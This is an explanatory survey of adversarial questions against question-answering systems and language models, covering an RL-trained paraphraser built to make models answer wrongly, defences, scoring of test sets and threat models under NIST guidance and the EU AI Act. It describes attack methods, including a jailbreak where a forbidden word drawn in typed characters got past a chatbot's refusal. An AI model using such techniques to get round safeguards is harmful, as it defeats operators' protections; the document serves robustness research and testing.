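Changing one keyword and paraphrasing a whole question test different things. If "density" becomes "destiny" and the answer changes, the tester knows which word was responsible. A paraphrase might turn "What is the density of gold?" into "For the metal gold, what figure expresses the mass in each unit of its volume?" Every word is correct, but the keyword is gone, the order is different and the question is longer. If a model fails, the tester can't tell which of these changes caused the failure.

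*Hallucination-R1* (September 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make other models answer it wrongly. Qwen2.5-3B learned by trial and error in two stages, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge.

The first stage taught the model to vary a question's wording without changing its meaning. The model wrote several paraphrases of each question. A paraphrase earned 1 point if the judge decided it meant the same as the original, plus up to 1 point for being unlike the others in its group. If the meaning had changed, it earned nothing.

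In the second stage, another copy of Qwen2.5-3B tried to answer each paraphrase. The training used about 7,000 questions from SimpleQuestions that this copy had answered correctly in their original form. For a paraphrase that kept the meaning, the reward was

R = 1 + R_div + R_halluc

where R_div is the score for variety and R_halluc is 1 if the answer was only roughly right and 2 if it was wrong. If the answer was still correct, the total reward was 0. A paraphrase with a variety score of 0.5 that caused a completely wrong answer would therefore earn 3.5.

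The table shows the results with one paraphrase per question.

| Model | SimpleQuestions: correct before | SimpleQuestions: success rate | TruthfulQA: correct before | TruthfulQA: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.86% | 9.91% | 82.78% | 6.20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.44% | 39.76% | 49.49% | 41.69% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.07% | 34.64% | 47.34% | 48.40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.12% | 34.83% | 31.27% | 55.06% |
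| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.25% | 40.12% | 31.14% | 47.97% |

GPT-5 was far more robust than the other models. Size alone doesn't explain its lead, since DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than Qwen2.5-3B but did about as badly on SimpleQuestions. The rates are higher for every model when the worst of five paraphrases is counted.

Flawed paraphrases may account for much of GPT-5's remaining 6.20% failure rate on TruthfulQA. The judge accepted 87.46% of the TruthfulQA paraphrases, but human annotators accepted only 83% of a sample based on 100 questions. This gap of about 4.5 points equals most of GPT-5's failure rate. The sample is too small to confirm the explanation, but a gap of this size couldn't explain failure rates of 40% or more.

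#### What the training added

The trained model's paraphrases made Qwen2.5-7B fail on 45.51% of the TruthfulQA questions it had answered correctly, compared with 30.34% for paraphrases from the same model before training. This gap may overstate the gain in the ability to confuse other models, because an invalid paraphrase counts as an unsuccessful attack and only 64.68% of the untrained model's paraphrases were valid.

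Dividing each success rate by the share of valid paraphrases gives about 52% after training and 47% before, assuming that share was the same for the questions Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly. DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained for the task, also reaches 52%, and its overall success rate of 50.77% was higher than the trained model's. Training therefore seems to have taught the small model mainly to preserve meaning. All these models were told to write paraphrases that would expose weaknesses, so the rates don't measure the effect of ordinary rewording.

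#### Length and sentence structure

The team checked whether the paraphrases that caused errors were simply longer or more complicated than those that didn't. For Qwen2.5-3B on SimpleQuestions, they compared the two groups by word count and by grammatical depth, meaning the largest number of links between the root of the sentence and any other word. The groups overlapped heavily on both measures, so neither length nor grammatical depth can explain most of the failures.

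Length and complexity may still contribute to the errors. The paraphrases that caused errors were, on average, slightly longer and more complex than the others. Paraphrases also tended to be longer than the original questions, and comparing paraphrases with each other can't measure how much harm that increase did.

The cause of the failures remains unclear. The team found that a question-answer pair moved further from the original pair in the model's internal representation when the answer was wrong. This is largely to be expected, since a wrong answer itself changes the pair. The printed cases are more informative. The correct answer to one question was "Greek", and two paraphrases led the model to answer "film" and "English". "English" is at least another language, while "film" suggests that the model no longer identified what kind of answer the question required.

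#### Comparing free answers with multiple choice

Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both this study and *Brittlebench*, with very different results. Its average multiple-choice score rose by about 2 to 3 points when GPT-4o paraphrased the questions, but the hostile paraphrases made it lose more than a third of its correct free-form answers on SimpleQuestions and more than half on TruthfulQA. Having answer options to choose from probably helped, but GPT-4o's paraphrases were also milder, and gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out in an average score. Testing the same paraphrases in both formats would show how much the options matter.

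*Brittlebench* also includes two tests in which models write their answers. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, word-level changes lowered Qwen3 32B's accuracy from 65.05% to 50.17%, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 53.75% to 50.53%. On HumanEval, a test of writing computer code, both models' accuracy fell below 2% because they copied broken words from the question into their programs, such as "numbe r" for "number", and the programs did not run. The logic was often still correct, so the low scores are weak evidence that the models misunderstood the questions.

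#### Training on the paraphrases

*Hallucination-R1* also used its paraphrases to train another model, Qwen3-8B, to answer SimpleQuestions, then tested it on up to eight paraphrases of each question. The training made the model more consistent without teaching it many new facts. The share of questions it answered correctly in every version rose from 6.08% to 16.93%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one version fell from 38.33% to 35.44%.

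The gain also appeared with paraphrases from DeepSeek-V3 (5.72% to 18.33%) and, to a lesser extent, on questions from PopQA (3.79% to 8.06%), so the model hadn't just learned one paraphraser's style. But the baseline model had no extra training, so training on the same questions in their original wording might have produced part of the gain.

### Restricting the model to valid options

A defence from June 2025 works without any retraining, but only for multiple-choice questions. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, give the program a list of allowed tokens, such as the letters A to D. At each step, the program subtracts a penalty from the probability of every other token. It adds up the results over all the steps and chooses the token with the highest total:

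Sᵢ = Σ (pᵢ − (1 − mᵢ)γ) / τ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i at each step, mᵢ is 1 if the token is allowed and 0 if not, γ is the penalty, and τ is a scaling factor.

Suppose that, in a single step with τ = 1, a model gives a blank space a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. Normally it would output the space, and the scoring program would mark the answer wrong. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the space to 0.4, which is still the highest score. A penalty of 1 lowers it to −0.4, so the program chooses B. (These probabilities are made up.)

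The researchers tested small Llama and Gemma models on questions with irregular spacing, such as an extra space after "Answer:". They combined the method with a prompt that specified the answers the model could give.

| Model and test | Normal spacing | Irregular spacing | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, CommonsenseQA | 62.08% | 34.31% | 56.09% |
| Gemma 3 1B, CommonsenseQA | 42.99% | 0% | over 40% |
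| Gemma 3 1B, MMLU | – | 0% | 39.02% |
| Gemma 3 1B, MMLU-Pro | – | 0% | 14.65% |

The new prompt did little by itself, and using both remedies worked best. The right penalty varied by model. Llama 3.2 1B did best at about 0.4, while Gemma improved sharply only near 1.

These gains are large, but Gemma's initial score of 0% suggests that the method repaired a fault in the form of its answers. Guessing letters would get about a quarter of MMLU's questions right, so Gemma must have been producing something other than a valid letter. The method forced it to produce one, and might therefore also help with the losses that quotation marks caused in *Brittlebench*.

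Yao and colleagues did not test misspelled or replaced keywords, and there is no reason to expect the same gains with them. If a model interprets "density" as "destiny" and ranks the wrong option highest, the method will return that option's letter. The method is even less useful for free answers, because the developer would have to list the permitted answers in advance.

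## Building a valid test set, scoring it and judging what it says about security

Many published success rates are hard to interpret because the researchers did not check that the altered questions still had the same correct answers, or did not ask the original questions a second time. Both checks are simple, and together they can halve a reported rate.

### The procedure, with an invented example

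A tester can build and score a set of adversarial questions in six steps:

1. Ask the system the original questions and mark the answers by a fixed rule.
2. Keep the questions that it answered correctly (the retained set).
3. Change a keyword in each one, and record whether the new word is a non-word or another real word.
4. Have people remove the altered questions that no longer have the original answer.
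5. Ask the remaining altered questions, and ask their originals again.
6. Work out the share of wrong answers, separately for the altered questions and the originals.

Checkers can also review the questions after the system has answered them, as long as they don't know which ones it got wrong. If they knew, they might look harder for faults in those questions, which would make the system seem more robust than it is.

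Suppose the retained set contains 400 questions, and the tester asks all 400 altered versions before the checkers have finished.

| Questions | Number | Wrong answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All altered questions | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Altered questions that the checkers rejected | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Altered questions that the checkers accepted | 320 | 64 | 20% |
| Originals of the accepted questions, asked again | 320 | 16 | 5% |

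The rejected questions have a high failure rate because a sensible reply to a question with a new meaning is wrong by the old answer key. Without them, the success rate falls from 30% to 20%. The 95% interval is

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 320) = 0.20 ± 0.044

or about 16% to 24%. Halving the width of this interval would take four times as many questions.

The system also got 16 of the original questions wrong the second time, although it had answered all of them correctly before. Some of its first answers were lucky. If a system answers a question correctly half the time, that question has a 50% chance of entering the retained set. Once it is there, the system has a 50% chance of getting it wrong when the tester repeats it unchanged.

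About 15 of the 20 percentage points are therefore due to the change. The interval around this figure depends on how many questions failed in both versions. It runs from about 11 to 19 points if all 16 questions that failed in their original form also failed when altered, and from about 10 to 20 if none did.

### What to ask the checkers

The wording of the checkers' task can change the result. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that replace words with synonyms until a model misclassifies a text. The texts were reviews rather than questions, and the model had to classify them as positive or negative. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "ride" to "motorbike".

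In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), TextFooler's developers asked people whether each altered text was similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average score was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for a collection of sentence pairs.

Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because most of the words are the same. They instead asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes had preserved the meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues recommend. The two studies used different samples, so the wording of the question may not explain all of the difference between their results, but the objection is a good one.

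This applies even more to short questions. Changing one word turns "Who painted *The Last Supper*?" into "Who printed *The Last Supper*?", and anyone would call the two questions similar. Many people would still answer Leonardo da Vinci, but others would think the question was about a reproduction.

A better check is to have people answer the altered question without seeing the original. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) applies this approach to altered texts in general. It compares people's accuracy on altered and original examples, and treats a statistically significant difference as a sign that many altered examples are invalid. It also checks whether an altered text is clear by itself before checking whether it keeps the original meaning.

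Many people don't know the density of gold however the question is spelled, so their answers may not show whether they understood it. The tester can let them look up the answer, give them a passage that contains it, or ask them to write what they think the question was meant to be. The last option takes the least time and works well for misspellings.

### Automatic filters

Programs can check thousands of questions at almost no cost, but the thresholds for passing a question are hard to set. Morris and colleagues used a grammar checker, which found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. They built a stricter version of TextFooler that accepted only changes that added no grammatical errors and passed two tests of similarity in meaning, one for each replaced word and one for the whole sentence. They chose the similarity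 thresholds by asking people which altered texts had kept their meaning.

With these filters, the average human rating rose to about 4, and the success rate across five collections fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The word-similarity threshold had the largest effect. Removing it raised the success rate to 53–87%, while removing the grammar check raised it by less than 2 percentage points.

Much of TextFooler's original success rate was clearly due to lenient filtering, but this drop doesn't mean that nearly all of its successes were invalid. Strict filters also reject harmless changes, which leaves the program with fewer replacements to try, and an average rating of 3.28 could come from a mixture of valid and invalid texts. The success rate for changes that really preserve meaning probably lies between the two sets of figures.

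Such filters work poorly on misspelled questions. A spelling or grammar checker would reject almost every non-word, and a similarity model may fail on the same misspelling as the system under test. Morris and colleagues write that a misspelling preserves meaning as long as readers can correct it, which is best tested by asking readers.

Programs can still filter out questions with obvious faults, such as a changed number or a deleted "not". For a knowledge-base system, a program can also check whether the altered question still has an answer. Almost half of the entity-swapped CWQ questions did not.

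If people can't check every question, they can check all the failures and a random sample of the successes, mixed together so that they can't tell which is which. In the invented example, that means checking 120 failures and perhaps 100 of the 280 successes. The tester would then estimate from that sample how many of the other successes were valid.

### Counting any failure among several variants

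Some studies write several versions of each question and count the question as a failure if the system gets any of them wrong. This can raise the reported rate a great deal. If a system has a 10% chance of failing on each of five versions, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ = 0.41

or 41%. In practice, failures tend to fall on the same questions. If exactly the same questions failed in every version, the rate would stay at 10%, and if no question failed more than once, it would be 50%.

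Random failures add up in the same way. A system that gets 5% of the original questions wrong each time they are asked would get 23% wrong at least once in five independent attempts. A tester who counts the worst of five altered versions therefore also has to ask each original five times.

If one altered version in ten no longer has the original answer, 41% of the questions will have at least one invalid version, again assuming independence. A program that keeps trying changes until the system fails will tend to find these versions, because they are the easiest way to get an answer that is marked wrong. This may be one reason stricter filters had such a large effect on TextFooler.

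Scoring each question by its worst version is still right when one failure is enough to do harm. Morris and colleagues define an attack's success rate as the share of inputs for which it can find a successful change. This measure suits cases where an attacker can keep trying, or where an operator needs every reasonable wording of a question to get the right answer, as with a question about the dose of a drug. But most people type a question once, so the average over the versions describes their experience better. A study can report both rates, along with the number of versions.

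### Questions written by people who see the model's evidence

A tester can have people write new questions instead of altering existing ones, and show them how a model responds as they write. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) did this in *Trick Me If You Can* with players of Quizbowl, a quiz for American schools and universities. A Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues that go from hard to easy, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer.

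The writers used a program that showed the model's five best guesses and highlighted the words that most influenced its top guess. For a neural network, the program used gradients to approximate each word's removal score. The writers then decided what to change.

The answer to one question was Johannes Brahms. The first draft named Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who had shown Brahms a piece of music, and the model answered correctly. Because Pohl's name appears in the Wikipedia article on Brahms, the writer replaced it with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein" and added a clue about who might have written the music. The model then answered Chopin. Later, the model recognised the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", but giving the title in German misled it.

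In total, 115 people wrote 1,213 questions, 807 of them against a word-matching search system and 406 against a neural network. Writers who gave up could submit a question that the model still answered correctly, so the set includes some of these.

These questions have no originals, so they have no retained set or success rate. Wallace and colleagues compared how well people and models answered them with how well they answered ordinary Quizbowl questions. Players answered 89.7% of a sample of 60 new questions correctly and 84.2% of 60 ordinary ones, which is not a statistically significant difference, but they answered the new questions significantly earlier. A neural network that none of the writers had targeted answered 54.1% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 32.4% of questions written against the search system.

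The human results rule out the objection that the new questions were simply harder. The new questions also hurt a leading Quizbowl system's performance in live matches. It had beaten a team of experts 475 to 200 on ordinary questions in 2017, but lost 300 to 30 to a comparable team on the new ones. The questions written against the neural network transferred less well and had little effect on the search system.

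Human writers also succeeded where a program had failed. When Wallace and colleagues tried an automatic paraphraser on Quizbowl questions, only 3% of its paraphrases were valid. Language models now paraphrase far better than that 2018 program, but the results from Alexa commands and *Hallucination-R1* suggest that their paraphrases need checking too.

Changing a single keyword is still the better way to find out which word caused a failure. In the Brahms question, the writer replaced a name and added a clue in the same draft, so either edit could have changed the answer.

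#### Measuring how adversarial a question is

A low score doesn't show whether a question is hard, ambiguous or adversarial. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, contrast "Who founded Tbilisi?", which is hard but clear, with "What is a capital of Georgia?", where "Georgia" could mean the country or the American state. Similar numbers of people might get both wrong. Their measure, AdvScore, separates such cases based on who gets each question right.

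AdvScore relies on item response theory, which examiners use to analyse school tests. The theory estimates the probability of a correct answer as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

where β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the difficulty of the question, and γ measures how sharply the question separates strong players from weak ones. If γ is 1 and a player's skill is 1 above the difficulty, p is 73%. If γ is 0, p is 50% for everyone, and the question reveals nothing about skill. A program estimates all three values from a large table of who answered what correctly.

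The score for a question is then

AdvScore = μ(1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

- μ is the probability that skilled people answer correctly minus the probability that skilled models do.
- κ rises from 0 towards 1 as γ increases, so it rewards questions that separate strong players from weak ones.
- δ measures how much the probabilities differ among the most skilled people, and is meant to penalise ambiguous questions.

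If skilled people have an 80% chance of answering correctly and skilled models have a 50% chance, with κ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the score is 0.3 × 1.9 / 1.1, or about 0.52. A negative score means models do better than people.

The penalty for ambiguity doesn't seem to work as intended. Sung and colleagues expect an ambiguous question to have a γ near 0. The first formula then gives every expert about the same probability of answering correctly, so δ is also near 0 and there is almost no penalty. The question still gets a low score, but only because people and models both have about a 50% chance of answering correctly, which makes μ close to 0.

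They calculated the score for four collections, using 9,347 human responses and ten models. Their own collection, AdvQA, averaged 0.31, and the *Trick Me If You Can* questions averaged 0.13. The other two, Bamboogle and FM2, had negative scores. But the human players differed between collections. Crowdworkers answered the Bamboogle questions, while AdvQA's players included teams of trivia experts, so part of the gap between their scores could come from the people rather than the questions.

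In 2020, the *Trick Me If You Can* questions were the most adversarial of the four collections, but their score fell sharply over the next four years as newer models came out. The newest models in the study date from 2024, and later ones may have overtaken people on AdvQA as well. A tester who uses an old set of questions has to check that people still outperform current systems on it.

Even skilled writers produce many unusable questions. AdvQA began with 399 questions from a writing competition, and only 182 remained after an expert editor and the players removed or objected to the rest. In earlier trials, Sung and colleagues found that crowdworkers often wrote ambiguous or badly formed questions.

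### When an altered question harms someone else

Someone who misspells a question to an assistant usually spoils only their own answer, although researchers often call altered questions attacks. To treat altered questions as a security problem, a tester needs a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they can do and whom they could harm. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classify attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. An ordinary user can submit questions and read the replies, which is enough for a black-box attack, but usually has no goal that involves a victim.

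A wrong answer can harm a patient even when nobody has attacked the system, for example if a nurse misspells the name of a drug and acts on the answer. Yigit and Amasyali list misdiagnosis and financial loss among the risks of attacks on question-answering systems, but a typing error could also lead to either. A test that uses realistic misspellings and reports the average success rate would measure this risk.

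#### Text from speech recognition or another program

A question can change between the person who asks it and the system that answers it. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which Carlini and Wagner could make a speech recognition program transcribe a recording as any text they chose by altering the recording very slightly. An attacker could use this to send a question or command to someone else's assistant. Yigit and Amasyali also cite attacks on voice-controlled systems, including Siri and Alexa.

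These attacks alter the sound, and the text that reaches the question-answering system may be perfectly spelled. A test with misspelled questions would therefore be a poor measure of how well the system withstands them. It would be a better measure of how well the system handles ordinary transcription errors, provided the errors in the test were real words, since speech recognition programs generally output real words.

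Other programs can also pass on altered text. For example, a language model might turn a customer's email into a question for a company database, and a changed word in the email would then affect the answer an employee receives. The harm could be greater if the model can also act on the answer. Vassilev and colleagues use a separate category, indirect prompt injection, for attacks that reach a model through material such as web pages and documents. These attacks usually insert instructions, whereas an adversarial question only changes how the system interprets a request.

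#### Answers that embarrass the operator

A reply can harm a system's operator without harming the user who provoked it. Users have provoked embarrassing replies, such as Tay's racist remarks and an assistant's insult in the 2019 offensive-language tests, but neither case involved an adversarial question.

A wrong answer to a badly misspelled question would probably embarrass a company very little, because a screenshot would also show the misspelling, but a wrong answer to a clear paraphrase would look worse. Someone who wants to embarrass the company can try many wordings and publish only the worst reply, so the worst-of-several count is the right measure of this risk.

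#### Loss of service

NIST's guide defines an attack on availability as deliberate interference that stops other users or programs from getting timely and reliable access. The single error message that Yuan and colleagues called denial of service doesn't meet this definition.

The evidence is better for energy-latency attacks, which use inputs that make a model consume unusual amounts of time or power. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have developed these attacks for many vision and language tasks, and that an attacker needs only the ability to submit inputs. One slow reply would rarely affect other users, but many at once could slow down a shared service. The usual success rate counts only wrong answers, so a tester would also have to record how long each reply took to detect this problem.

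#### Getting past a filter

Changing a keyword can also help a user get an answer that the operator wants to withhold. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers drew a forbidden word as a picture made of typed characters. The chatbot refused the request when the word was written normally but answered when it was drawn. Here the attacker wants the system to understand the question but the safeguard to fail, so a correct answer counts as a successful attack.

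Real attackers don't always need advanced methods. The guide cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). Of about 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Misspelling a forbidden word is about as simple, so it makes sense to include misspellings in tests of a filter.

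### What official texts ask for

#### NIST's guide

Vassilev and colleagues classify Jia and Liang's added sentences as evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters an input to make a trained model give a wrong result. They also write that altered text has to preserve the original meaning. A deliberately misspelled question that keeps its meaning would fit this category, but an accidental misspelling would not, because their guide excludes inaccuracy and other failures that occur without an attacker.

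The guide is voluntary and creates no legal duty to test with adversarial questions. Its most relevant advice is that developers should test a defence against strong attackers who know how it works, because many published defences failed once someone designed an attack specifically against them. By this standard, the retrievers trained and tested on misspellings from the same program have had only a weak test of security.

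#### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules on robustness only for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include stand-alone ones in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI built into certain regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. An assistant that answers general questions would not normally be high-risk, but one that helps assess job applicants might be.

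Article 15 covers accidental and deliberate errors in separate paragraphs. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which predates the July 2026 amendment, paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. A user's typing error or a bad transcription seems to fit this description.

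Paragraph 5 deals with unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". It would probably cover someone who secretly changes another person's question. It is less clear whether an ordinary user who deliberately misspells a question counts as an unauthorised third party, since that user is allowed to ask questions.

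The article doesn't prescribe any specific test, including one with altered questions. Providers have to state in the instructions for use how accurate their system is and how they measured this, and the Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte et al. (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and offer their analysis as a contribution to such methods. A provider could reasonably use a checked set of misspelled questions as evidence under paragraph 4, but the article sets no passing score.

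The details may come from technical standards, which are voluntary but help companies show that they comply. In spring 2026, the European Commission reported that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed their August 2025 deadline and were still working on the standards.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS.
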